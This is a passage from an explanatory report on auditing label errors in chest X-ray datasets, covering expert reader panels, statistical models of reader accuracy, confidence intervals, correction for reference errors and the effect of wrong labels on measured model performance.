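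Radiologists disagreed about fractures because some had overlooked them. Once one reader pointed out a broken rib, the others usually accepted it. The any-reader rule gave about the same agreement without discussion. If 40% of radiologists would notice a faint fracture, a majority of three would report it only 35% of the time and a majority of nine only 27%, but at least one of three would report it 78% of the time. The rule also accumulates false alarms. If each of three readers wrongly reports a finding on 5% of normal images, and their errors are independent, at least one will do so on 14%. The rule therefore suits findings that readers often miss but rarely report by mistake.

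Oedema and cardiomegaly raised a different problem, which was how much fluid or enlargement should count. When the panel discussed disputed cases of oedema, they usually decided it was absent. On one image, most of the panel had called the heart normal until the outvoted radiologist measured its width against the chest and convinced the others. Setting a written threshold before the reading starts could prevent some of these disputes.

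For airspace opacity, radiologists often saw the same shadow but disagreed about what it was. In one panel, they initially disagreed over whether 51 images showed opacity or oedema. After discussion, the panel labelled 20 as opacity, 11 as oedema, 15 as both and 5 as neither. But the two panels' agreement on opacity barely changed, so discussion did not make the labels noticeably more reproducible.

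Agreement on nodules fell slightly because one panel used the "hedge" option more often, and the researchers counted hedges as positive. Each panel discussed an image with a possible pneumothorax at the top of a lung, and they settled on opposite answers. After discussion, one panel still marked more images positive than the other for every finding except fractures, by 25 to 66 images per finding. Radiologists who discuss images together may therefore settle on a standard that another panel would not share.

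Duggan and colleagues recommend the any-reader rule for fractures and, to a lesser extent, pneumothorax. They suggest clear thresholds and discussion for oedema and cardiomegaly. They think a majority vote may be enough for types of opacity and for nodules, although some of these cases may need another kind of scan. They base this advice on agreement between panels, which is evidence that the methods are reproducible but cannot establish that they are accurate.

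### Dominant voices and extra opinions

In a discussion, a senior or confident reader can talk colleagues out of a correct answer. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* describes a panel of three whose members could see one another's opinions. The researchers had appointed a facilitator to make sure everyone could speak, but one member still felt that not everyone had an equal share in the discussion. The researchers thought another member's limited clinical experience might be the reason. They also cite earlier research in which a majority vote after separate assessments was about as accurate as a forced consensus.

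The cancer study by Huh and colleagues also gives some reason for caution. The table compares five ways of producing reference labels, including meetings between colleagues at two of the hospitals. The last row covers a type of statistical model described in the next part of this section.

| Method | Cancers detected | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Most experienced radiologist alone | 70.2% | 94.2% |
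| Majority vote of seven | 68.8% | 100% |
| Meeting of two colleagues | 62.2% | 100% |
| Meeting of three colleagues | 60.4% | 98.2% |
| Statistical model of all ten readers | 72.6% | 100% |

The radiologists who met detected the fewest cancers, perhaps because they persuaded one another to dismiss faint shadows. But there was only one meeting of each size, so these particular radiologists may have detected fewer cancers to begin with.

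Anonymous discussion removes the influence of names and job titles, and taking turns in random order stops one person from always answering first. A forceful comment can still sway the others, and readers who see their colleagues' labels no longer answer independently. Duggan and colleagues did not run panels with named members for comparison, so their results do not show how much anonymity helped.

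Whatever the format, readers should record their own answers before any discussion. In *Are two readers more reliable than one?*, a study of neck ligaments on MRI, two readers examined every image separately, then resolved their differences. Their combined reading was more reproducible than the expert's alone. The researchers advise against going straight to a joint reading, because it leaves no way to measure how much the readers differ.

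Many studies, including that of Fytas and colleagues, use a less laborious form of adjudication, in which two people read every image and a third decides the disagreements. Critics object that the adjudicator adds only one more opinion, which is true for a yes-or-no label. If two independent readers are each right 80% of the time, both are right on 64% of images, both are wrong on 4%, and they disagree on 32%. An adjudicator who is also right 80% of the time brings the share of correct labels to 64% + 0.8 × 32% = 89.6%. A majority vote of three is equally accurate, so adjudication saves about two thirds of the third person's work but does not improve the labels.

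A more accurate adjudicator, who is right 95% of the time, raises the total to 94.4%. Even a perfect adjudicator could not raise it above 96% because, as in discrepant analysis, nobody re-examines the images that both readers got wrong.

Discussion helps more when a reader brings new evidence, as the radiologist who measured the heart did, than when the image is ambiguous and the readers can only repeat their impressions.

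### Estimating each reader's accuracy

A majority vote gives a careless reader the same weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate readers' error rates from their answers without knowing the correct answers.

*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the model. Each image belongs to a true category that nobody observes, and each category has a prevalence. For each true category, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", each reader has a probability of giving each possible answer. For yes-or-no labels, these probabilities reduce to the reader's sensitivity and specificity.

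In an invented example, readers A, B and C label 200 images.

| Pattern of answers | Images |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 94 |
| A differs from B and C | 42 |
| B differs from A and C | 42 |
| C differs from A and B | 22 |

To keep the arithmetic short, half the images in each row have a "yes" majority and half a "no" majority. Each reader's sensitivity then equals their specificity, and the estimated prevalence stays at 50%. The method has four steps. *DAiSEE* (2016), a video dataset of viewer engagement, used the same steps to combine its labels.

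1. Use the majority vote as a provisional label for each image.
2. Compare each reader with the provisional labels. A and B each match on 158 of the 200 images (79%), and C matches on 178 (89%).
3. Use these accuracies to calculate the probability that each image shows the finding.
4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the provisional labels, and continue until the numbers stop changing.

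The third step uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{answers}) = \frac{t\,L_1}{t\,L_1 + (1-t)\,L_0}$$

Here $t$ is the prevalence, $L_1$ is the probability of the readers' answers if the finding is present, and $L_0$ is their probability if it is absent. For example, A and B might say "yes" for an image and C might say "no". If the finding is present, A and B are right and C is wrong, so $L_1$ = 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.11 = 0.069. If it is absent, $L_0$ = 0.21 × 0.21 × 0.89 = 0.039. With $t$ at 50%, the probability that the finding is present is about 64%. In the next round, this image counts as 0.64 of a positive and 0.36 of a negative.

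| Round | Accuracy of A and B | Accuracy of C | Probability when A and B say "yes" and C says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 89% | 64% |
| 2 | 75% | 88% | 54% |
| 3 | 73% | 88% | 50% |
| 4 | 73% | 89% | 47% |
| Final | 70% | 95% | 22% |

The method's final labels follow C even where A and B agree on a different label. It can identify C as the best reader because A and B each agree with C on 68% of the images but with each other on only 58%. If the three readers make mistakes independently, the most accurate one will agree most with the others. Dawid and Skene described the procedure, called expectation-maximisation or EM, as "slow but sure".

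### When readers share mistakes

The method assumes that, for a given true answer, one reader's mistake doesn't change the chance that another reader will make the same mistake. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption and acknowledges that it simplifies reality, but notes how useful the model has been.

When the assumption fails, the model can rank the readers in the wrong order. Suppose A and B trained together and always make the same mistakes. Each is right 80% of the time, while C, who works independently, is right 95% of the time. Because A and B agree on every image, the model estimates their accuracy at 100%. C agrees with them on only 77% of images, so the model estimates C's accuracy at 77%.

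With three readers and yes-or-no answers, this problem can't be detected from the data. The eight possible patterns of answers give seven independent proportions, and the model needs all seven to estimate its seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. That leaves no data to test the assumption. More readers help, but according to *Latent Class Analysis*, an article on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, researchers with ten or fewer tests can rarely tell which form of dependence is present.

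Newer models allow for shared mistakes. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, published in July 2026, notes that ignoring these mistakes can bias estimates of both accuracy and prevalence. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* used simulations to confirm the bias in accuracy estimates, but still found the simple model, which ignores shared mistakes, much better than treating one imperfect test as a gold standard. For an auditor, this favours the statistical model over relying on a single senior radiologist, but does not show that the model beats a majority vote.

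In the cancer study, Huh and colleagues found that the statistical model came closest to the true diagnoses. The model, which used all ten readers' answers, detected 72.6% of the cancers, compared with 68.8% for the majority of seven readers, a difference of about two of the 50 cancers. More than a quarter remained undetected because the model only reweights the radiologists' answers and cannot add findings that none of them saw.

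Pullin and colleagues point out that the EM procedure often estimates a reader's error rate as exactly zero or one. This is implausible, because a reader who made no apparent mistakes on the 20 positive images in a small audit could still miss the next one. Their software starts from a weak assumption that readers are right about 60% of the time, then revises it using the data.

*BayesPath* (November 2026) adapts the method to an AI system that classifies tissue on microscope slides, counting each view of a slide as a separate vote. The researchers checked the estimates against the known tissue types and found that the method had identified the system's main confusions, such as mistaking heart tissue for other muscle, without being given the correct labels.

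### Tests outside the image

An outside test can reveal mistakes that all the readers share. Johnson and colleagues describe the database of the Japanese Society of Radiological Technology, which contains 247 chest X-rays with nodule labels confirmed by later CT scans. CT shows the chest in slices, so a rib or the heart is less likely to hide a nodule. Such datasets are small because most patients with a chest X-ray never have a CT scan. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) note in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* that many conditions have no error-free test.

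CT can also show an abnormality that isn't visible on the X-ray, so a label based on CT may not match what the readers were asked to judge. In *Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs*, 618 people at health screenings had an abnormality that needed follow-up, mostly according to CT. Three radiologists who re-examined these people's X-rays could see an abnormality in 405 cases, and a clear one in only 227. In the 213 cases where they saw none, a negative label is wrong if it describes whether the person has an abnormality, but correct if it describes whether the X-ray shows one.

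A label can correctly record that a patient has a nodule even when the nodule is not visible on the X-ray, so an auditor can check presence and visibility separately. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, published in July 2026, radiologists used CT to establish whether each of seven findings was present, and then judged whether it was visible on the matching X-ray. Judging visibility is still subjective, and radiologists who know from the CT where the nodule is may see a shadow they would otherwise have ignored. Readers who have not seen the CT could check these judgements.

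Pathology can confirm a cancer, but Huh and colleagues point out that some patients are too ill for a biopsy or an operation, so a sample of proven cancers leaves them out. The time between scans also matters. In their study, the median gap between X-ray and CT was 16.5 days for the cancer patients. This is probably harmless for most tumours, but a pneumothorax can appear or disappear in that time.

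Later events can serve as evidence when no single test is decisive. *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* counted an X-ray as positive for pneumonia only if the original radiologist had reported pneumonia, the patient had received antibiotics, a later scan showed improvement, and the patient had recovered clinically. A negative case needed a negative report, a clear CT within a day and no antibiotics. These rules gave 20 positive and 30 negative images with well-supported labels. But they excluded every patient whose X-ray report later proved wrong, so an auditor could not use such a sample to measure how often the reports are wrong.

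Follow-up over several years raises the opposite problem, because the disease may have begun after the X-ray was taken. *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* used X-rays from an American lung-screening trial that enrolled people from 2002 to 2004 and recorded lung cancers until the end of 2009. A cancer diagnosed in 2009 does not prove that a "no nodule" label from 2003 was wrong. An auditor who relies on follow-up therefore has to set a time limit. A short limit misses slow-growing cancers that were already present, and a long limit counts cancers that began after the X-ray.

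## Calculating a label error rate from an audit

The radiologists in the data Shapley study rejected 20 of the labels on 100 random images. Those readings can give an error rate of 21%, 18%, 14% or less than 10%, depending on how an auditor accounts for the mix of labels, the readers' own mistakes and the definition of pneumonia. The study reports only the count of 20, so the rates below are calculated from its published figures.

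### The observed rate and its interval

The readers reached a majority for yes or no on 95 of the 100 images. Excluding the other five gives an observed error rate of 20/95, or 21%. Another random 95 images would have given a slightly different figure, and a 95% confidence interval describes this variation. If researchers repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

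The simplest interval, named after Wald, is the observed rate plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the observed rate and $n$ is the number of images. Here it runs from 13% to 29%. The Wilson interval is more reliable in small samples:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z$ = 1.96, $p$ = 0.21 and $n$ = 95, the interval runs from 14% to 30%. Its midpoint is 22% instead of 21%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains that this shift towards 50% keeps the interval from collapsing to a single point or extending below zero.

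The Wald and Wilson intervals nearly agree for 95 images but differ for a handful. If readers reject four labels out of four, the Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%, implying no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 51% to 100%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, recommends the Wilson interval because its coverage stays close to the stated 95% with as few as three observations. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) notes that the intervals from a third method, Clopper-Pearson, tend to be too wide unless the sample is large, although the method is often called the gold standard.

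All of these intervals cover only the luck of the draw. They would be just as narrow if the readers had misunderstood the label.

### How many images, and from how many patients

To choose a sample size, an auditor can turn the Wald formula around:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Here $p$ is the error rate the auditor expects and $d$ is the acceptable margin. For an expected rate of 20%, $n$ is 246 with a margin of five percentage points and 1,537 with a margin of two. These totals count only images for which the readers settle on an answer, so if they leave 5% undecided, the auditor needs to sample 259 images to end up with 246.

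A margin of five points is too wide to be useful for a label that is wrong 2% of the time. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* argues for setting the margin in proportion to the error rate. Five points is a quarter of a 20% error rate, so the equivalent margin for a 2% rate is half a point, which would require auditing 3,012 images.

The formula also assumes that the images are unrelated, but many images in ChestX-ray14 show the same patients. Oakden-Rayner counted 13,302 patients with more than one image, whose images make up 84% of the dataset. The 2,225 patients with more than ten images account for 45%. Many of them were probably in intensive care, where radiologists do not keep mentioning an enlarged heart in the daily reports. The same label error then repeats across a patient's images, and a reader learns little more from checking five of them than from checking one.

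Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives as

$$D = 1 + (m-1) \times \text{ICC}$$

where $m$ is the average number of images per patient in the sample. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, is 0 if an error on one image says nothing about the patient's other images, and 1 if a patient's labels are always all right or all wrong. Dividing the number of images by $D$ gives the number of unrelated images that would be equally informative.

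Suppose an auditor takes three images from each of 82 patients, for a total of 246. With an ICC of 0.5, $D$ is 2, so the sample is equivalent to 123 unrelated images and the margin widens from five points to about seven. With an ICC of 1, it is equivalent to only 82 images, one per patient. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* makes the same point about surveys of medical practices, where measuring a second patient identical to the first has no advantage.

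The problem is probably minor for the data Shapley sample. Tang and colleagues do not give the number of patients, but 100 images drawn at random from a collection this large should include only a pair or so from the same person. It matters more in audits of thousands of images, or of all the images from a few patients. Researchers can't adjust for it if their records don't link images to patients. *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer* lacked these links, so it calculated Wilson intervals as if every image were independent.

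### Weighting the sample back to the dataset

The 100 random images came from a set of 2,000 in which 10% had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% in ChestX-ray14. To estimate the rate for the whole dataset, an auditor calculates it separately for each label and then averages the two in the dataset's own proportions:

$$e = w_{P}\,e_{P} + w_{N}\,e_{N}$$

The weights $w_P$ and $w_N$ are the shares of images labelled "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" in the dataset, here 1% and 99%. The error rates for the two labels are $e_P$ and $e_N$.

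Five of the random images had a pneumonia label. The readers rejected four of these labels and were undecided about the fifth. They also rejected 16 of the 95 "no pneumonia" labels and were undecided about four. The weighted error rate depends slightly on how the undecided cases are counted.

| Undecided images | "Pneumonia" labels wrong | "No pneumonia" labels wrong | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
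| Counted as correct | 4 of 5 | 16 of 95 | 17.5% |
| Left out | 4 of 4 | 16 of 91 | 18.4% |
| Counted as errors | 5 of 5 | 20 of 95 | 21.8% |

In the middle row, 17.4 of the 18.4 percentage points come from "no pneumonia" labels. Scaled up to 112,120 images, that would be about 19,500 missed pneumonias and 1,100 false ones. The 95% confidence interval for the weighted rate is about 12% to 27%.

The five pneumonia labels hardly affect the weighted error rate. Using the lower of Oakden-Rayner's two figures, 40% of pneumonia labels wrong, the rate would be 17.8% instead of 18.4%. But five images are far too few to judge the pneumonia labels themselves. If half of all pneumonia labels were wrong, there would be about a 6% chance that four picked at random were all wrong, so the readers' four rejections do not clearly contradict her results.

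The same five images matter a great deal if the auditor wants the error rate for the 2,000 images instead. The random set should have contained about ten pneumonia labels but by chance contained half that. Weighting the pneumonia labels at 10% and the other labels at 90% raises the estimated error rate from 21% to 26%, and ten of those 26 percentage points come from four images.

An auditor who needs a reliable error rate for the rare label should use an enriched sample. Estimating an error rate near 50% to within five points takes 385 images. At 1% prevalence, a random sample would need about 38,500 images to include that many labelled pneumonia. The auditor could instead draw 385 images labelled pneumonia and 246 of the rest, then weight the results. This works only if the images are drawn at random within each label. For the data Shapley sample, the "no pneumonia" images among the 2,000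 must also be typical of those in the full dataset.

### Were the 16 new pneumonias really missed?

If the readers were right, about 17% of the images in ChestX-ray14 show pneumonia, although only 1% carry the label. This gap could mean that the text-mining missed almost every case, or that the readers used the word "pneumonia" more loosely than it is used in the dataset.

The second explanation may well be right, because pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration are hard to tell apart on an image, as Oakden-Rayner argued, and the radiologists had only three possible answers, with no other name for a hazy patch in the lung. If the dataset labels an image "infiltration" and the radiologists label it "pneumonia", that counts as an error even if everyone saw the same patch.

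The re-reading for the RSNA competition supports the same interpretation. Radiologists found pneumonia-like opacities in 8% of images labelled "no finding" and in 32% of those labelled consolidation or infiltration. Tang and colleagues' readers overturned 18% of "no pneumonia" labels, which is between these figures and about what would be expected if they were also reporting suspicious opacities. Some of the 16 overturned labels are still probably real omissions, since even some images labelled "no finding" had opacities.

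The votes were also close, with only three of the 16 images getting three votes for pneumonia. If an auditor overturned "no pneumonia" labels only when the readers were unanimous, the weighted rate would fall to between 3% and 4%. That rule is too strict for a best estimate, because it accepts the dataset's label whenever the readers split, but the drop means that most of the measured errors depend on one reader's vote.

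Tang and colleagues offer the list of images on request, so a reader could test the explanation by looking up the other dataset labels on these 16. If ten of them already had a label for consolidation or infiltration, for example, and the auditor treated those ten as differences in wording, the weighted rate would drop from 18.4% to 7.5%.

### Correcting for the readers' mistakes

Readers also make mistakes even when the definition is clear, and in most audits these mistakes make the labels look worse than they are. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no labels are wrong, and the readers' reference label is wrong on a random 5% of images. For five of the 100 wrong labels, the reference is also wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, it matches those labels and the audit misses the errors. The reference is also wrong for 45 of the 900 correct labels, which the audit counts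 as errors. The audit therefore counts 95 + 45 = 140 errors, a rate of 14% instead of 10%.

The general case follows the same steps. Let $e$ be the true error rate of the dataset labels and $r$ the error rate of the reference, and suppose that the two kinds of mistake are independent. The label and the reference differ when exactly one of them is wrong, so the observed rate $q$ is

$$q = e(1-r) + (1-e)r = r + e(1-2r)$$

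and solving for $e$ gives

$$e = \frac{q-r}{1-2r}$$

The table applies this to the 20 errors in 95 decided images, before any weighting. The intervals treat $r$ as known exactly, and negative values appear as zero.

| Error rate of the reference | Corrected error rate of the labels | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21% | 14% to 30% |
| 5% | 18% | 10% to 28% |
| 10% | 14% | 5% to 25% |
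| 15% | 9% | 0% to 22% |
| 20% | 2% | 0% to 17% |

If the majority vote were wrong on 21% of the images, the readers' mistakes alone could account for every error in the audit.

The votes suggest a rough value for $r$. Pairs of readers disagreed on 23% of the random images. If three readers were each wrong on 13% of images, independently, pairs of them would disagree about that often, and their majority would be wrong on about 5%. The actual figure could be lower, because some disagreements involved an "unsure" answer, or higher, because shared mistakes do not show up as disagreement.

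### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

The correction is a special case of a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, write it as

$$\rho = \frac{\rho^* + \beta - 1}{\alpha + \beta - 1}$$

where $\rho^*$ is the share of people who test positive, $\alpha$ is the test's sensitivity and $\beta$ is its specificity. In an audit, the "disease" is a wrong label and the "test" is the comparison with the reference. If the reference is wrong equally often on correctly and wrongly labelled images, both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ equal $1-r$, and the formula reduces to the one above.

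Readers seldom miss faint pneumonias exactly as often as they report ones that aren't there. The difference matters because most labels are "no pneumonia". When such a label is wrong, the audit detects the error only if the readers see the pneumonia, so $\alpha$ is their sensitivity. When the label is right, the audit confirms it only if the readers see no pneumonia, so $\beta$ is their specificity. The readers overturned 17.6% of the decided "no pneumonia" labels. If their majority vote has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the corrected error rate is 14.8%. If the sensitivity is 95% and the specificity is 90%, it is 8.9%. False alarms distort the estimate more than misses do because many more of these images are healthy than show pneumonia.

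For images labelled "pneumonia", sensitivity and specificity swap roles. With the first pair of values, the rejection of all four labels gives a corrected error rate of 106%. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible result means the observed rate does not fit the assumed accuracy. Here, the sample of four images is too small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) also reports impossible rates, from a check of whether titles suggested by language models existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the automated checker's specificity was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

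The correction is also unreliable when its denominator, $\alpha + \beta - 1$, is small, because small changes in the data then produce large changes in the result (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). If readers are no better than chance, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer.

### Shared mistakes

The correction can fail completely when readers repeat the dataset's mistakes. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong. The readers make the same mistake on 100 of these, perhaps because they can see the label, and are wrong on 40 of the 800 correctly labelled images. They disagree with the other 100 wrong labels and with 40 correct ones, so the audit finds 140 apparent errors, or 14%. The readers' own mistakes, 100 repeated and 40 new, also come to 14%. Even an auditor who knew that rate exactly would therefore calculate a label error rate of (14% −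 14%) / 72% = 0, when the true rate is 20%.

Without correction, the audit would have given 14%, which is closer to the true 20%. An auditor should therefore use the simple formula only if the readers could not see the labels and had no obvious reason to make the same mistakes. Even blinded readers may share some errors with the reporting radiologist, such as missing a nodule behind a rib.

### Where the readers' error rate comes from

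An auditor can measure the readers' accuracy by checking some of their answers against better evidence, such as CT scans taken the same day. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* says the Rogan-Gladen approach requires unbiased estimates of accuracy for the application at hand, which here is the audit. Readers who are 95% accurate on clear-cut cases with matching CT scans may do much worse on a random sample of hospital X-rays.

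A small check can also leave the corrected rate very uncertain. Edwards and colleagues illustrate this with a survey of pregnant women in East Africa. A rapid HIV test was positive in 12 of 225 women (5.3%). The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance came from the estimate of specificity, which was based on only 32 people without HIV.

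The same would happen in a chest X-ray audit. Suppose an auditor checks the readers' majority against CT on 50 images and finds five mistakes. That puts $r$ at 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 21%. As $r$ rises across this interval, the corrected rate for the data Shapley sample would fall from 18% to zero, even before allowing for sampling error in the original sample.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combined sampling uncertainty and uncertainty about a judge's accuracy in one interval. The judge was an automated system that decided whether comments from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, and the researchers estimated its accuracy from a small validation set. They drew whole papers at random with replacement, because comments on the same paper are related. They then drew new values for sensitivity and specificity from the range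 the validation set allowed and applied the Rogan-Gladen formula. They repeated this process 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. A label audit using this method would draw patients instead of papers.

The resulting interval is often too wide to support a conclusion. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting an automatic scorer reduced the difference between two versions of an AI test from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. When nobody has checked the readers, showing the corrected rate for several plausible values of $r$ is more honest than choosing one.

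### Estimating errors without a trusted reference

Latent class models, such as Dawid and Skene's, don't require knowing the readers' accuracy in advance. An auditor can enter the dataset label as one more reader, and the model then estimates the label's error rate along with the readers'. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* covers the same problem in medicine when no test is perfect.

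A simplified version shows where the information comes from. Suppose that the dataset label and readers A and B each have an accuracy that is the same for positive and negative images, and that they make mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and they agree on a share $a$ of the images, then

$$2a - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

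There are three pairs, so there are three equations for the three unknown accuracies. For the dataset label, $L$, the solution is

$$(2p_L - 1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{LA}-1)(2a_{LB}-1)}{2a_{AB}-1}$$

In a hypothetical audit, the label agrees with each reader on 77% of images, and the readers agree with each other on 90.5%. The right-hand side is 0.54 × 0.54 / 0.81 = 0.36, so $p_L$ is 80% and the label's error rate is 20%. Comparing the labels with either reader alone would have suggested an error rate of 23%.

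The full model allows sensitivity and specificity to differ. Two readers and the label provide just enough data to estimate its unknowns, leaving none to test its assumptions. Three readers and the label provide 15 independent proportions for nine unknowns, which leaves six degrees of freedom to test whether the model fits.

The result still depends on the readers making errors independently of the label and of each other. In the invented audit, suppose the readers can see the label and sometimes follow it, so that each agrees with it on 90% of images, while they still agree with each other on 90.5%. The same calculation now gives an error rate of about 6% instead of 20%. If the readers are blinded but share mistakes with each other, the calculation overestimates the error rate. In the original example, raising their agreement with each other to 98% raises the estimate to about 22%.

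The model also has to assume that readers are better than chance, because otherwise it would fit the data equally well with "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" swapped. Simple versions assume that a reader is equally accurate on easy and difficult images, which is rarely true.

A latent class model also cannot settle what the finding means. It treats the truth as whatever best explains the pattern of answers. If three radiologists call every hazy patch pneumonia, the model will count every hazy patch as pneumonia, and the dataset will appear to have missed many cases. For the data Shapley images, it would probably count most of the 16 disputed labels as errors, just as the majority vote did. Fitting the model would also require each reader's answer for each image, and the published table gives only totals.

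### One error rate by two routes

Another way to check an error rate is to measure it twice by different methods. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* for MedCalc-Bench, a dataset of text instead of images. It tests whether AI models can calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of stroke, from written case notes. To produce the answers, its makers had GPT-4 extract facts from the notes and ran scripts to calculate the scores.

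Ye and colleagues checked the 1,047 test questions in two ways, both with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. First, they gave the model each original answer and its derivation, and had it assess whether the answer was sound. They ran it five times per question and counted an answer as a likely error if at least four runs rejected it. This gave 279 likely errors, or 26.6%. Then they had the model calculate each score from the notes alone, again five times. Enough of the runs agreed on 887 of the questions. The new result differed from the original by more than 5% on 220 of these, and on another 66 the model found that the question had no answer. This gave 286 errors, or 27.3% of all 1,047 questions.

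The two rates are almost identical, but the calculations were not very independent because both relied on the same model. If it misapplied a scoring rule, it could have made the same mistake each time. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the match as a consistency check, not direct validation. Running the model five times removes random slips but not an error it makes every time.

Two methods can also produce matching totals while finding different errors. If the lists of 279 and 286 questions were unrelated, they would share only about 76. The overlap measures agreement better than the totals do, and anyone can count it because the researchers published the output of both stages.

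The 27.3% also depends on how Ye and colleagues treated the 160 questions where the runs did not agree. They kept these questions in the total but counted none as errors. Excluding them gives a rate of 286/887, or 32%, and counting them all as errors gives 43%. The researchers therefore call 27% a likely underestimate.

Three physicians, all co-authors, provided a more independent check, but only on 50 of the 286 flagged questions. They divided the 50 among themselves and worked out the scores, in most cases without seeing either answer. They agreed with the original answer on 10 and with the new one on 37. If they rejected the original answer at the same 80% rate across all 286, about 229 would be confirmed errors, or 22% of the test set. The true share could be lower, because the researchers drew the 50 from a list ranked by how far the two answers differed. It could also be higher because,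 as in discrepant analysis, the physicians checked none of the 601 questions where the new answer matched the original, so they could not find mistakes that GPT-4 and Gemini had both made.

A separate clinician review, cited by Ye and colleagues, recommended removing only 10.3% of the test questions. Recommending a question's removal doesn't necessarily mean its answer is wrong, so the figures are not directly comparable. Definitions also cause problems in this dataset. Some case notes cover several weeks, but the question doesn't specify which day's score to give. Some formulas have also changed. To convert a high dose of methadone into its morphine equivalent, older American guidance multiplied it by 12, while the current guidance uses 4.7, so whether an answer is correct can depend on which guidance is applied.

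### What an audit report must state

No guideline in this literature is specific to label audits, but those for studies of diagnostic tests and imaging AI cover most of what a reader needs. Of the 16 publications reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, 13 call for researchers to define the reference standard or describe how people labelled the images. The most detailed is the 44-item checklist in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas, Gatti and colleagues, 2024). It calls for precise definitions and, wherever grading is subjective, example images. Researchers should also describe possible errors in the reference standard, explain how they chose the sample size, and account for every image they excluded.

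The table compares the main requirements for an audit with what Tang and colleagues reported. Their paper was about a method for valuing training data, and they did not set out to estimate an error rate for ChestX-ray14.

| What to state | Data Shapley study |
|---|---|
| Written definition of the finding | None for pneumonia |
| How the images were chosen | At random from 2,000 images with extra pneumonia labels |
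| Number of patients | Not given |
| Reason for the sample size | Not given |
| Number and qualifications of readers | Three radiologists; experience not given |
| What the readers could see | Dataset labels and Shapley values hidden |
| Agreement between readers | Vote totals for each set of images |
| Undecided images | Number given, but not by dataset label |
| Errors for each dataset label | Given |
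| Uncertainty | Tests comparing the sets, but no confidence intervals |

An audit can satisfy a reporting checklist and still have a poor reference standard. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI for dental X-rays, criticises CLAIM, STARD 2015 and three other guidelines for covering how researchers produced the reference labels but not whether those labels were independent of the test under study. In an audit, the dataset label takes the place of the test, so auditors should report whether the readers saw that label or the written report behind it, and whether any reader had helped to build the dataset.

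The most useful addition is a file with one row per image, giving the patient's code, the dataset label, each reader's answer and the image's chance of selection. Other researchers could then change the weights, count the undecided images differently, fit a latent class model, or look up the dataset's other information on the 16 disputed pneumonias.

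## How corrected labels change the measured performance of models

A model's test score depends on how often its answers match the labels, so wrong labels in the test set can raise or lower the score. If a label is wrong, a correct answer counts as a mistake, and a wrong answer that matches the label counts as correct.

### Unrelated mistakes and learned mistakes

Suppose 100 of the yes-or-no labels on 1,000 test images are wrong. Three hypothetical models are tested on these images. Models A and B each misclassify 100 images, and model C misclassifies only 50. The mistakes of A and C are unrelated to the label errors, so few of them fall on mislabelled images. Model B was trained on labels made by the same software as the test labels, and it reproduces 80 of the 100 wrong labels.

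| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Mistakes that match a wrong label | 10 | 80 | 5 |
| Mistakes that the labels expose | 90 | 20 | 45 |
| Correct answers counted as mistakes | 90 | 20 | 95 |
| Measured accuracy | 82% | 96% | 86% |

Correcting the labels would raise A's score by eight points and lower B's by six. It would also change the ranking, because B scores ten points higher than C on the uncorrected labels, even though C is the better model.

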